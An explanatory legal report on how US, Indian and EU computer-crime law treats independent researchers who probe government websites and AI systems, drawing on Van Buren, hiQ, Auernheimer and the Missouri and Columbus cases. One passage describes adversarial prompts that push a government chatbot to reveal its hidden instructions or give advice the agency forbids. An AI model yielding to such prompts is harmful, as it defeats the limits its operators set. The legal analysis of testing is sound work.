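# Legal exposure of independent researchers who test government digital and AI systems

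## Independent testing of government systems and the legal risks it carries

Independent testers of government systems are people who examine public websites, databases and AI systems without being hired by a government. They look for faults, such as a page that leaks personal data or an algorithm that treats two equal applicants differently. Many report what they find to the officials in charge, and some publish it. Legislatures wrote their computer-crime laws with thieves and saboteurs in mind, but much of that law depends on whether the owner gave permission, which outside testers often don't have.

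The people who test government systems independently include professional security researchers, journalists, academics, and staff of civil-society groups that check whether public algorithms are fair. Some are students, like the 19-year-old in India who found ways into the portal on which examiners mark national school exams, as ThePrint reported in *How a 19-year-old student hacked CBSE's OSM portal, exposed vulnerabilities* (2026). Ordinary users also find faults by accident, and *Recommendations for Federal Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* (Schaffer, Mell and colleagues, 2023), written for the US standards institute NIST, counts them among the usual sources of reports.

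Researchers' motives also vary. For *Improving the Processes for Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities to Government Entities in India*, Saini, Prakash and Hickok (2019) interviewed a handful of Indian security researchers, several of whom described reporting flaws to the state as a duty. In return they wanted only a repair and perhaps a thank-you email or a certificate with an official seal. All of them had trouble reporting flaws; either they could not tell which office to write to, or they never learned whether anybody had read the report. The sample is small and the researchers were describing themselves, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common good motives are.

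Probing means testing a system from outside, without a contract, to learn how it behaves or fails. Good-faith research also depends on motive. It is testing meant to find and fix faults, done in a way designed to avoid harm, and each law or policy adds its own conditions.

### Why government systems are different

Missouri's education department left teachers' Social Security numbers open to the public on its website for about ten years. A department official later told police that the fault had exposed 576,000 numbers, according to Krebs on Security (2022). Teachers had to give the state their numbers to get certified, so they could not switch to a more careful provider, as a shop's customers can. The department therefore faced no pressure from customers leaving, which made outside scrutiny more important.

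The state can also be the system's owner, the complainant and the prosecutor at once. A government that resents a report already employs the police, whereas a company would have to persuade them to take an interest. Josh Renaud, a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, noticed the Missouri fault in October 2021. The newspaper told the department and held the story until the data was offline. Governor Mike Parson then called the reporter a hacker and referred the case to the state Highway Patrol and a county prosecutor, as the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker recounts in *Missouri governor labels reporter a hacker, threatens criminal prosecution*. The division that maintained the website was part of the governor's administration, but the decision to prosecute was not his. He was still voicing confidence in a prosecution in late December, and the county prosecutor declined to bring one in February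 2022.

Agencies control only part of the technology they use. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, an agency can correct the way it has set up a system but depends on the vendor to repair a bug in a commercial product. Permission to test can also depend on the vendor. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA tells other agencies to check that a vendor allows security testing before they invite the public to test a hosted system. If the vendor refuses, the agency must leave that system out. A citizen looking at a government web page usually has no way of knowing whose computer is behind it, and so whose permission is needed. A chatbot may also involve another company, the developer of the underlying model.

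A state AI deployment is an AI system that a public body uses to decide, advise, score, identify or answer, whoever built or hosts it. The number of such systems is growing. The US Office of Management and Budget listed 3,611 AI use cases at 56 federal agencies for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, and chatbots were among the common types, as Global Government Forum reported in *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than doubles* (2026). The growth rate is uncertain. Brookings, in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, puts it at 69%, while the official comparison gives 105%, and warns that agencies report on themselves and do so inconsistently. Outsiders cannot reach all of these systems, and a tool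 that summarises documents for staff, for example, will mostly be hidden from them.

### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a fault that lets someone do what the system's owner meant to prevent. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a vulnerability privately and delays publication while the owner repairs it. The alternative is full disclosure, in which the finder tells the owner and the public at the same time. Saini and colleagues note that some finders choose full disclosure when they think an owner has failed to act on a report. In the European Union, each country's computer emergency team coordinates between the finder and the vendor, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

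A disclosure policy is a system owner's published rules on what outsiders may test, how to report faults, and what the owner promises in return. CISA (2020) ordered each US federal civilian agency to publish one. A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a fault. The two often go together but don't have to, and CISA offers agencies a sentence stating that reporters waive any claim to payment.

AI evaluation is the structured testing of what an AI system can do, where it errs and whether its safeguards hold, usually by giving it many inputs and scoring the outputs. A third-party evaluator is a person or organization that does this testing and is neither the system's developer nor the agency that uses it. An algorithm audit examines the decisions of an automated system, often to learn whether it treats some groups of people worse than others. An auditor without access to the code has to infer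 this from the results.

The security terms don't describe these last activities well. A benefits algorithm that scores one ethnic group too harshly may have no vulnerability in the sense above, because nobody has bypassed any barrier the owner set up. An agency whose disclosure policy covers only security flaws has therefore promised little to the person who uncovers the bias.

### What a tester may face

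A tester can face a criminal charge, a civil claim, a regulatory penalty, or the cost of an investigation that ends without any charge. One piece of research can lead to several of these.

In Missouri, the governor's office pointed to the criminal offence of tampering with computer data, a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in jail and a $2,000 fine. A conviction would also have left the reporter with a criminal record.

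In a civil claim, the claimant asks for compensation or a court order and need not show that anyone committed a crime. The same conduct can lead to both a civil claim and a criminal charge. Saini and colleagues explain that under India's Information Technology Act, a person who accesses a computer without permission may owe compensation, and commits a crime if they did so dishonestly or fraudulently.

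Governments sometimes bring civil claims against researchers. In 2024 attackers stole data from the city of Columbus, Ohio, and published it. The mayor told local media that the data was encrypted or corrupted, but David Leroy Ross, a security researcher, gave reporters samples showing that some of it was readable. The city sued him, seeking $25,000 in damages, a temporary restraining order and a permanent injunction, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). By early October it was notifying 500,000 people of the theft. The parties settled that month. Under the Franklin County Court of Common Pleas' *Agreed Permanent Injunction* (2024), the city dropped its suit and each side bore its own costs. Ross, who had no lawyer, accepted a permanent ban on spreading personal identifiers from the stolen data, or anything from two databases used by the city's police and prosecutors.

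Ross was sharing data that others had stolen, so the case is an imperfect guide to what happens to people who test systems themselves. The law professor Raymond Ku told CNBC that such suits are rare, but he worried that this one could deter others from coming forward, according to Case Western Reserve University's summary of his remarks, *Law's Raymond Ku analyzes lawsuits against data security researchers* (2024).

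Supervisory bodies can impose regulatory fines without going through a criminal court, and data protection authorities are the most likely to do so. In January 2022 the Belgian Data Protection Authority fined an individual researcher €1,200, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, over a study of the political leanings behind tweets about a French scandal. He had put raw data from the study online with the account holders still identifiable. In its *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), the authority accepted that he had meant no harm and had quickly taken the files down. It also noted that someone connected with his research institution had suggested publishing them. It nevertheless refused him the exceptions for science and journalism and found a fine appropriate. The case did not involve a government system, but EU data protection law applies to the handling of personal data whatever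 its source, so a tester who keeps citizens' records as evidence runs a similar risk.

The easiest of these risks to overlook is an investigation that ends without charges. The FBI told Missouri officials that there had been no actual network intrusion, but the Highway Patrol still spent 175 hours on the case. According to Krebs on Security, its 158-page report concluded that Renaud had done nothing wrong and had seen only public information. Shaji Khan, a professor who had helped the newspaper verify the flaw, was also threatened and had a lawyer speak for him. The affair lasted four months. Renaud called the decision not to charge him a relief, but said it "does not repair the harm done to me and my family".

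It also left the law unsettled. The prosecutor said there was an argument that Renaud had broken the law, but that pursuing a misdemeanour was not worth the county's money. No judge ruled on that argument, so prosecutors could still use it against another reporter.

### When each protection helps

Lawyers use "safe harbour" for any rule or promise that protects conduct from legal action if stated conditions are met. These protections take effect at quite different times, and a tester who mistakes one for another may discover the error too late.

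A system's owner can reduce a tester's legal risk by stating in advance what outsiders may do. A tester who stays within those terms has authorisation, meaning permission to use the computer or a part of it. In CISA's template, the agency promises to treat research that follows its policy in good faith as authorised, and not to recommend or pursue legal action over it. The agency cannot bind others, so if somebody else sues, it promises only to make the authorisation known. Inviting vulnerability reports is different from permitting tests. In 2019, Saini and colleagues found four Indian government bodies that accepted such reports, but none gave researchers permission in advance.

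A non-prosecution policy applies later, after a complaint has reached a prosecutor but before any charge. By then the police may already have questioned the tester or taken a laptop. The policy instructs prosecutors not to charge certain conduct, but the offence remains in law. It applies only to prosecutors who answer to whoever issued it, it does not prevent civil claims, and a later government can withdraw it. The Missouri case ended through one prosecutor's judgement about that case alone, which was weaker protection than a policy because nobody could have relied on it beforehand.

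A defence at trial is the last protection to take effect. The tester can argue, for example, that the access was permitted or that the required intent was missing. This defence does not depend on a promise from the owner or the prosecutor, and a win can clarify the law for others if a higher court sets it out in a written ruling. By the time of the trial, however, the tester has already been investigated and charged, and has probably paid a lawyer.

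Under a statutory exemption, conduct that meets certain conditions is not an offence, or is not punishable. Testers can plan their work to meet those conditions from the start, and police, prosecutors and judges must all respect the exemption. Someone must still decide whether the tester met the conditions, which may require an investigation. An exemption from a criminal offence also does not prevent a civil claim or a data protection fine unless the legislature extends it to them.

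Advance permission is probably a researcher's best protection against the burden of an investigation, because an owner who has agreed to a test is unlikely to call the police about it.

### Six test acts

Which of these risks and protections matter depends on what a tester did. The six acts below range from reading data that a server sends everyone to deceiving a public office. Testers often combine them, and the first can lead within minutes to the third and fourth.

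1. Reading the code that a public page sends to the browser. A web page arrives as text, which the browser turns into the layout on the screen, and any ordinary browser can display the text itself. That is where Renaud found the Social Security numbers. The visible page did not show them.

2. Changing a number in a web address and seeing another person's record. Some sites give each record a number and put that number in the address. If the server does not check who is asking, a different number brings up a stranger's file. The tester has asked for a page to which the site offered no link.

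3. Logging in with a password found in that public code. Developers sometimes leave a working password in the text that every visitor's browser receives. A tester who types it into the login page goes past a barrier, though one whose key the owner had handed out.

4. Copying records as proof. Officials may deny that a flaw exists or that it matters, and a saved record is hard to argue with. The copy also puts other people's personal data on the tester's own machine. CISA's template asks researchers to stop testing as soon as they have established that a vulnerability exists or have come across sensitive data.

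5. Sending adversarial prompts to a public government chatbot. An adversarial prompt is input written to make an AI model do what its operator tried to prevent, such as revealing its hidden instructions or giving advice that the agency has ruled out. The tester types into the same box as every other visitor and uses no password.

6. Applying to an automated public service under invented identities to measure unequal treatment. The tester submits pairs of applications that match in everything except one trait, for instance a name that suggests a particular ethnic origin, and compares the outcomes over many pairs. No security flaw is at issue. But every application contains false statements to a public body, and real officials may spend time on it.

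## What counts as access without permission

The United States, India and the European Union all forbid entering a computer without permission, but define the forbidden act differently. In India, entering without permission is enough to break the law. EU law also requires that the intruder get past a barrier, and American judges have been moving towards a similar requirement, though the US statute does not spell one out. The difference matters most to a tester who finds an unguarded record on a government website.

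### The three laws, element by element

Section 1030(a)(2) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code is the part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) most likely to apply to testers. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and so obtains information from a federal agency or from any "protected computer". Protected computers include every computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means every computer on the internet, so the law covers a city's web server as well as a federal one. A person exceeds authorized access by entering a computer with permission and then obtaining or altering information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter".

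Section 43 of India's IT Act, which the Income Tax Department reproduces in *Penalties, Compensation and Adjudication*, lists acts that are forbidden without permission from a computer's owner or another person in charge of it. The most relevant to testers are accessing the computer and downloading, copying or extracting data from it. Section 2 of *The Information Technology Act, 2000* defines access to include instructing or communicating with a computer's logical or memory resources. Requesting a web page fits that definition, so nearly everything a tester does online is access, and its legality under section 43 depends on permission. The Act was still the governing law in August 2026, when the home ministry proposed an amendment. *IT Act amendment proposed* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the change would raise the rank of the police officers who may investigate.

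Article 3 of the European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires member states other than Denmark to make it an offence in their own law to intentionally access all or part of an information system "without right" and "by infringing a security measure". They may exclude minor cases. Article 2(d) defines "without right" as access that the owner or another right holder has not authorised, or that national law does not permit. Read literally, the second "or" would make access wrongful if either kind of permission was missing. The European Commission, in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2017), instead read the definition as protecting anyone who has permission from either the owner or national law.

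| Element | US: CFAA, section 1030(a)(2) | India: IT Act, section 43 | EU: Directive 2013/40, Article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Accessing a computer and obtaining information | Accessing a computer, or downloading, copying or extracting its data | Accessing all or part of an information system |
| Source of permission | Not stated | The owner or the person in charge | The owner, another right holder, or national law |
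| Security barrier | Not in the text, but courts look for a "gate" | Not required | Required, though states may go further |
| Minor cases | No exception | No exception | States may leave them out |
| Result | Crime | Compensation, or a crime if dishonest or fraudulent | Crime under national law |

### Van Buren and the closed gate

Because Congress did not define "authorization" in the CFAA, American courts disagreed for years about when a person lacked it. Several federal appeals courts held that people broke the law if they used a system for a forbidden purpose, even if they were allowed to use that system. Others held that the law covered only people who got into systems or information that were closed to them.

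The Supreme Court took up that dispute in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant who had taken money to search a licence-plate database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for law-enforcement purposes. Both sides therefore accepted that he had permission to enter the database, but disagreed about whether he had exceeded it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), much depended on the word "so" in the phrase "not entitled so to obtain". The government took it to mean "in that manner or in those circumstances", which would have made it a crime to break the department's rule about purposes. Van Buren took it to refer back to the use of a computer, so that his reasons did not matter if he could get the information by using the computer.

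The Court agreed with Van Buren by six votes to three. Justice Barrett's opinion described a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either can or cannot enter a system, and either can or cannot enter a particular area inside it. An employee who may open Folder Y but not Folder X does not break the CFAA by taking something from Folder Y for a bad reason, but can commit an offence by taking something from Folder X. Justice Thomas, dissenting, compared computers with land, where someone who has permission to enter for one purpose trespasses by entering for another.

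The ruling helps testers because reading an open file does not become a federal hacking offense just because an agency objects to the reader's motive. But by the same reasoning, a tester who goes past a gate that is down lacks permission, even if they meant to help the agency.

The Court did not say what a gate is made of. In footnote 8 it declined to decide whether only technological limits count, or whether "limits contained in contracts or policies" can count too. The Congressional Research Service sets out three ways to read this:

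- A written rule might close off a whole area, although it cannot restrict the purposes for which people use an open one. An employer that banned staff from a computer's games folder might then have put up a gate without installing a lock.
- The test might be mostly technological, with written terms helping to show what a lock means. If an organisation shares a password and its policy lets people use it, the password prompt keeps out fewer people than it seems to.
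- The Court may have wanted to leave room for earlier rulings that an owner can withdraw a person's permission by letter.

The digital-rights group EFF argues that a website cannot easily create a gate by drafting its terms cleverly. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, finds a clue in footnote 9, where the Court linked authorisation to authentication, meaning whether a user's credentials get them past the gate. Kerr, a law professor who had urged the Court to adopt a purely technological test, concedes that footnote 8 puzzled him. The majority gave the narrow view some support by warning that punishing every breach of a computer-use policy would turn millions of ordinary people into criminals. Still, a notice on a government website forbidding visitors to open certain pages would raise the question the Court left unanswered.

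### Public pages and guessed addresses

Unlike Van Buren, most outside testers have no login. The best-known ruling on visiting a site without one concerns LinkedIn, the professional networking site. The analytics company hiQ used automated programs to copy profiles that LinkedIn's members had made public. LinkedIn's user agreement prohibited this, its systems blocked about 95 million automated copying attempts a day, and in 2017 it wrote to hiQ demanding that it stop. hiQ sued and won an order letting it continue during the case.

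The federal appeals court for the western states upheld that order twice, the second time after *Van Buren*. Judge Berzon (2022), in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation*, sorted computers into three kinds: those open to the public, which nobody needs permission to use; those that require permission the visitor has; and those that require permission the visitor lacks. On this view, the gate test applies only where the owner requires permission, because a public web page has no gate. A letter telling one company to stay away therefore bans that company but does not create a requirement that visitors get permission.

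Berzon relied partly on Congress's reports on the CFAA, which had compared the offence with breaking and entering. That comparison makes little sense for a page anyone can open. She also applied the rule that courts should read an ambiguous criminal statute narrowly. But she added that a server hosting a public site may also contain areas that require permission, and that entering those without it would break the law.

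The ruling protects researchers less than its language suggests. hiQ only had to raise "serious questions" to keep a temporary order, so the court never finally decided whether its copying was lawful. The decision binds federal courts only in the western states, though courts elsewhere may find it persuasive. The case also involved profiles that LinkedIn's members had chosen to make public, unlike records that a faulty government site exposes by accident.

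Andrew Auernheimer's case involved a leak of that kind, though from a company. In 2010 the telephone company AT&T had a login page for iPad customers that filled in a customer's email address whenever the web address contained the serial number of that customer's SIM card. Daniel Spitler noticed this, changed one digit of the number, and saw a stranger's email address. He and Auernheimer refined a program that tried other serial numbers and collected 114,000 email addresses in a few days. Auernheimer gave the list to a reporter at Gawker, a news site. A jury in New Jersey convicted him of conspiring to violate the CFAA and of identity fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

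In *United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer* (Chagares, 2014), an appeal court threw out the conviction only because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Spitler had worked in California and Auernheimer in Arkansas, the servers were in Texas and Georgia, and nothing that made up the crime had happened in New Jersey. The court did not say whether changing the number was unauthorised access, so the ruling should give little comfort to people who test websites.

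The Third Circuit came closest to ruling on the question of permission in a footnote about New Jersey's computer-crime law, which requires prosecutors to prove that the accused got round a password or some other barrier in code. Judge Chagares observed that the trial had produced no evidence of this, and that the program had collected what AT&T "unintentionally published". The law firm Seyfarth, in *Third Circuit Signals Pro-Defendant Interpretation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2014), took the footnote as a hint about the federal law, which uses similar words. That may be right, but the court said in the same footnote that it did not need to resolve the point.

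According to another remark in the opinion, a person who accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information has completed the federal offence even if they never look at the information and destroy it at once. A tester who immediately deletes a stranger's record therefore does not undo any offence already committed.

### What a barrier requirement changes

The EU directive addresses two questions that American judges have had to work out for themselves. Its definition of the offence requires the breach of a security measure, so it does not oblige states to punish a tester who meets none. A recital, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation but is not binding by itself, adds that a breach of a user policy or terms of service should not be the sole basis for prosecution.

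States may punish more than that, and many do. The European Commission compared national laws as they stood in May 2017 and found that Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, France, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and the United Kingdom, then still a member, did not require the offender to bypass any security measure. Sixteen other states, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, did. A tester who bypassed no security measure could therefore commit the access offence in Portugal but not in Spain. The survey is nine years old, and some of these countries limited the offence in other ways. Luxembourg, for example, required a special intention.

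The directive does not define "security measure" either. A login page clearly is one, but it is less clear whether the term covers a check that the programmers forgot to install, or a login page that somebody can bypass by typing in a different address. The exception for minor cases could help a tester who has seen only one harmless record. The European Union's legislators gave insignificant damage or risk as an example of what makes a case minor, but they let each member state decide which cases qualify.

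Section 43 contains none of this. An Indian agency can make the same claim against an uninvited visitor whether it secured its database or left it open to the public. In a presentation on the Act, India's national auditor, CAG (2021), describes unauthorised access as "any kind of access" without the permission of the owner or person in charge. The presentation has no legal force, but it closely follows the section's wording.

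Indian law must recognise some implied permission to use a public website. Otherwise, everyone who opened a ministry's home page without asking first would owe compensation. The dispute will be over how far that permission extends. Because the legal definition does not require bypassing a barrier, a tester has no clear limit to follow and has to guess what the owner would have agreed to.

### Does an open door imply permission?

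All three laws raise a long-standing dispute over whether leaving a system unprotected amounts to permission to access it. Defenders of testers argue that an owner who sets up a web server to send a page to anyone who requests it has allowed that access, whatever they privately wanted, because visitors can't know the owner's wishes without a visible sign such as a password prompt. Berzon recounts that a US House of Representatives committee took a similar view in 1986 about a related law on stored messages. The committee thought people could reasonably treat material as public if they reached it without encountering warnings, encryption or password requests.

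The counterargument is that failing to secure a system is not consent to access it. A householder who forgets to lock the back door has not invited the neighbours in. The people whose records are exposed are in a still weaker position, because they never controlled the security. Prosecutors in the Auernheimer case extended this argument to customers, saying he should have had permission from each of the roughly 4,500 in New Jersey whose numbers the program had used. Chagares rejected that as a reason to hold the trial in New Jersey, because Auernheimer had no prior duty to ask them. Section 43 and the directive don't make the exposed person's consent the test of access either. Permission comes from the owner or whoever is in charge under section 43, and from the owner, another right holder or national law under the directive.

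Each position produces absurd results when taken to its limit. If a server's granting a request always counted as permission, exploiting a vulnerability would never be unauthorised access, because every successful exploit gets the server to grant a request. If the owner's unspoken wishes always decided, a person who followed a search result to a page that an agency had forgotten to take down would be an intruder.

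Kerr separates real barriers from what he calls speed bumps by asking what people generally understand to be someone else's private space. This is probably the most workable approach for a judge, but it is harder for a tester to use because people disagree about whether a numbered web address counts as private space.

### Reading the code of a public page

Josh Renaud, the Missouri reporter, looked at the code of a web page his browser had already loaded. This is the safest of the tests under all three laws because it requires no further request to the server.

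On Berzon's reading of the CFAA, there is no access restriction to bypass, so a federal charge would probably fail. But American states have their own computer-crime laws, which need not follow the federal one, and the threat to Renaud came under Missouri's law.

In the EU, a tester who fetches a publicly available page has not infringed a security measure. Where national law does not require such an infringement for an offence, the tester can still argue that the agency authorised the public to fetch the page.

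In India, the tester has accessed the server in the Act's broad sense, but with the same implied permission as everyone else who opened the page. An official might argue that this permission covered only what appears on the screen, and that saving numbers from the page's code was "extracting" data without permission. This argument is weak because every visitor's browser downloads the same code, but the wording of section 43 does not rule it out.

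### Changing a number in a web address

Here the law is least settled, and small differences in how the site works could decide a case.

Suppose first that the tester has not logged in, and that the server will give any record to anyone who supplies its number. An American defence lawyer would argue that this part of the site has no gate, citing the emphasis on credentials in Van Buren's footnote 9 and the Auernheimer footnote. A prosecutor would answer that personal records are plainly closed to strangers, and that the agency's mistake did not open them. The defence has the stronger argument under Berzon's reasoning, because she looked for information that the owner had marked as private by requiring some form of permission, but no ruling described here settles the question. The defence is weaker if the tester does what Spitler did. AT&T's servers answered only browsers that identified themselves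 as iPads, so he made his browser identify itself as one. A court could treat that check as a minor obstacle or as a gate.

A tester might instead log in to their own account and change the number to see somebody else's file. This looks much more like Folder X, because the site requires a login and the tester's credentials were meant to give access to only part of what is behind it. A prosecutor could say that the tester exceeded authorised access, and the defence would have to argue that an area is not closed to a logged-in user if the site fails to block them from it.

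The same distinction matters in EU states where access is an offence only if it infringes a security measure. If the site has no login, there may be nothing to infringe. If it has one and the changed address leads around it, a prosecutor can argue that the login was the measure and that the tester got past it. The defence would reply that the login never covered that address, so the tester did not infringe it. In states that don't require a security measure, the tester can't use this defence and must argue that they had a right to the page or, where national law exempts minor cases, that theirs was minor.

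Section 43 is the least favourable of the three for the tester. An agency that publishes a site so that citizens can see their own records has hardly agreed to let them see other people's. The tester can argue that the server offered the record to anyone, but this shows only that the agency failed to prevent access, not that it gave the permission the section requires. The tester can then only hope that a court would read implied permission generously for a public site, which the text neither requires nor rules out.

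### Logging in with a password found in the code

Everybody recognises a working login page as a barrier. A tester who types in a password meant for someone else probably commits the access offence in the United States, whatever their motive. Berzon cites an earlier ruling by the same court that a former employee acted without authorisation by using current employees' logins, even though the logins worked.

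A tester who uses a password found on an agency's public page can best argue that the agency gave it to everyone by publishing it. The Congressional Research Service gives a similar example of an organisation that shares its password, but that organisation also has a policy of letting people use it. An agency that publishes a password by accident has no such policy. A tester who realises that the password was published by mistake also knows that the agency did not mean to let them in, which makes it hard to plead an honest misunderstanding.

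In EU states that require an infringed security measure, the defence could argue that a tester who logged in with a working password didn't infringe one. That argument seems unlikely to work, because the directive has a separate offence of supplying tools for these crimes and lists passwords among the tools. The drafters evidently expected people to commit illegal access with working passwords. The exception for minor cases might still help a tester who logged in once, looked at nothing and left.

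Under section 43, a tester who logs in with an exposed password has accessed the computer without the owner's permission. The section does not distinguish between stolen, guessed and publicly visible passwords. Testers in any country can lower the risk considerably by reporting an exposed password without trying it. They have then only read a public page, although they cannot prove that the password works.

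## Intent, and the stricter rules for government systems

Intending to enter a system is different from intending to cause harm or make a gain there, and both are different from having a good motive. Someone who logs in to a city's tax portal with a password found in its public code, looks at one page and emails the city about it meant to enter, but meant well and did not intend any harm. In the United States and the EU, intentionally entering without permission is usually enough for a crime. India's general computer offence also requires dishonesty or fraud, which should protect most testers, but that requirement does not apply if the government has formally declared the system a protected one.

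### What each law requires

In 1986, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the CFAA's basic access offence. Senators worried that "knowingly" might cover a person who stumbled into someone else's file. According to the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors (2015), they wanted to reach people with a "clear intent to enter, without proper authorization". A tester who honestly believed a page was public lacks that intent, but one who uses a password they know belongs to somebody else has it, even if they have a good reason.

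In the United States, a first offence of obtaining information carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for private financial gain, acted to further another crime or civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. The Department of Justice counts invasion of privacy among those civil wrongs. A bug bounty might also count as private financial gain if collecting it was the tester's main reason for accessing the system.

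The EU directive likewise requires intentional access, and recital 17 says the directive does not impose criminal liability on people who act "without criminal intent". Its two examples are a person who does not know that the access was unauthorised and a person whom a company has assigned to test its security. An uninvited tester who knows that the owner has not agreed fits neither example. A defence lawyer could reply that these are only examples, and that "criminal intent" must mean more than the intention to enter, which the offence already requires. That reading is reasonable, but the recital covers only what the directive requires states to punish, and a state may punish more.

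### "Dishonestly" and "fraudulently" in Indian law

Section 66 of *The Information Technology Act, 2000* makes it a crime to do any act listed in section 43 "dishonestly" or "fraudulently". The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine of 500,000 rupees, or both.

Section 66 takes its definitions of the two words from the Indian Penal Code, which the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS) replaced in July 2024. The Ministry of Law and Justice (2024) announced that references to the old code in other Acts now mean the new one. The Bombay High Court has since held that this announcement is not "law", but it still applied the new code's equivalents of the offences listed in a money-laundering statute, as Verdictum reported in *Bombay High Court* (2025). The same reasoning should apply to section 66, and the two codes define these words in nearly the same way.

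Under section 2 of the BNS, a person acts dishonestly if they intend to cause wrongful gain to one person or wrongful loss to another. Wrongful gain is property that someone obtains by unlawful means without being entitled to it, and wrongful loss is property that someone entitled to it loses by unlawful means. A person acts fraudulently if they act "with intent to defraud but not otherwise", according to the text on devgan.in, a website of Indian statutes.

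The code does not define "defraud". In *Dr. Vimla v. Delhi Administration* (1963), India's Supreme Court held that defrauding someone requires both deceit and injury, and that the injury need not be financial. The accused had bought a car in her young daughter's name and signed the insurance papers as the daughter. The court acquitted her because the deception had brought her no advantage and caused the insurer no loss.

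A tester who opens one record and reports the flaw is in a similar position. Using another person's password may be a kind of deceit, but the tester does not intend to injure anyone and takes no property. A prosecutor would have a better case against someone who refused to describe the flaw until the agency paid, since that looks like an attempt at wrongful gain. Copying a database is harder to classify because the parties would have to argue whether citizens' records are property and whether an agency that still has the originals has lost any.

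### Does a well-meaning intruder owe compensation at most?

Under Indian law, a person who enters without permission but without dishonesty could face more than the compensation that Saini and colleagues' account might suggest is the limit. Section 66 depends on dishonesty, but several other provisions of the Act don't. Section 76, for example, allows the authorities to confiscate any computer "in respect of which" somebody has contravened any provision of the Act. That includes section 43, so on a plain reading a tester who has committed no crime could still lose a laptop. Section 76 has an exception for a person whom the court finds not responsible for the contravention, but none for good motives.

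The claim is also incomplete, because the police can arrest a researcher before a judge considers anyone's intentions. Section 77B makes offences punishable with three years or more in prison "cognizable", so the police can investigate and arrest without first going to a magistrate. Under section 80, an inspector or more senior officer may enter a public place, including a hotel or a shop, and, without a warrant, search and arrest anyone there whom the officer reasonably suspects of an offence under the Act or of being about to commit one.

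India's code of criminal procedure, the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, limits arrests for offences that carry up to seven years in prison, as those under section 66 do. Section 35 of the code requires the officer to have a reason for the arrest, such as preventing the suspect from tampering with evidence. Otherwise the officer should send a notice to appear. This protects testers less than it might, because digital evidence can be deleted in seconds, which makes the risk of tampering easy to cite. The police could also argue that the limit doesn't bind them in a public place, since section 80 applies "notwithstanding" the general procedure.

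Officers may seize property that they suspect is connected with an offence. For a tester, that usually means the laptop and phone, which may hold messages that show the tester acted in good faith.

An offence with a three-year maximum is bailable, so a person arrested under section 66 has a right to bail. A court can also approve a settlement that ends the case, with exceptions such as offences that affect the country's "socio economic conditions". For an offence that carries ten years, the judge decides whether to grant bail, and the Act does not allow a settlement.

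The police need only suspect dishonesty to take these steps. A tester's own email to the agency will often prove everything else, because it records who entered the system, when and how.

### Good faith as a defence

Section 84 of the IT Act bars lawsuits and prosecutions against the central and state governments, the official who supervises digital-signature providers, and people acting on that official's behalf, for what they do in good faith under the Act. An uninvited tester is not acting on the government's behalf, and no matching section protects researchers. Parliament did consider science in the Act's sections on obscene material, which exempt publications justified as being for the public good in the interest of science, literature, art or learning.

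A tester could instead raise a defence from the general criminal law. Section 19 of the BNS (reproduced on devgan.in as *BNS Section 19*) excuses a person who knowingly risks causing harm if they have no criminal intention to cause it and act in good faith to prevent other harm to people or property. The BNS extends its general exceptions to offences under special statutes, so the defence is available in principle against a charge under the IT Act.

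Section 19 fits security research badly, though. The harm to be prevented must be serious and imminent enough to justify the risk, and a flaw that has exposed records for years may not seem imminent to a judge. Good faith under the code also requires "due care and attention", so a careless tester with good motives would fail. And the prosecution could argue that the section excuses only knowing that harm was likely, while the tester is accused of acting without permission.

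### Protected systems and the Aadhaar database

Under section 70, the central government or a state government can declare a computer resource a protected system by notification in its official gazette. The resource must directly or indirectly affect "critical information infrastructure", meaning computers whose failure or destruction would debilitate national security, the economy, public health or safety. Anyone who accesses a protected system in violation of the section, or tries to, faces up to ten years in prison and a fine with no stated limit.

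The text, which also appears in the Income Tax Department's *Protected system*, does not contain the words "dishonestly", "fraudulently" or "intentionally". Indian courts often presume that a crime requires a guilty mind when a statute does not mention one, so a judge might acquit a person who got in by accident. The presumption would be much less help to a tester who meant to get in but had no bad motive.

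Section 70 also makes permission harder to obtain, because the government authorises people to use a protected system "by order in writing". An encouraging email from the person who runs the website may not be enough, even if that person thinks it is.

The Central Identities Data Repository, India's largest identity database, holds the fingerprints, iris scans and personal details behind Aadhaar, the twelve-digit number that the government issues to residents. Section 38 of the Aadhaar Act of 2016 punishes anyone who intentionally accesses the repository, or copies data from it, without authorisation from the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs it. In 2019 Parliament raised the maximum prison term from three years to ten, and the minimum fine is one million rupees. The offence requires intention but not dishonesty. A court can take up a case under section 38 only if the Authority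 complains, so the organisation that a security report might embarrass decides whether the researcher can be tried for this offence. The government declared the repository a protected system in 2015, so section 70 also applies to it.

These rules do not cover every website that displays Aadhaar numbers. A tester who finds a list of these numbers on a state welfare department's page has not entered the repository, and section 70 applies only if a government has notified that department's system too.

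### When access becomes cyber terrorism

The heaviest penalty in the IT Act is life imprisonment, for cyber terrorism under section 66F. One half of the definition does not cover good-faith testers, because it requires an intent to threaten India's unity, integrity, security or sovereignty or to strike terror. It also requires actual or likely consequences such as deaths, damage to property or harm to critical information infrastructure.

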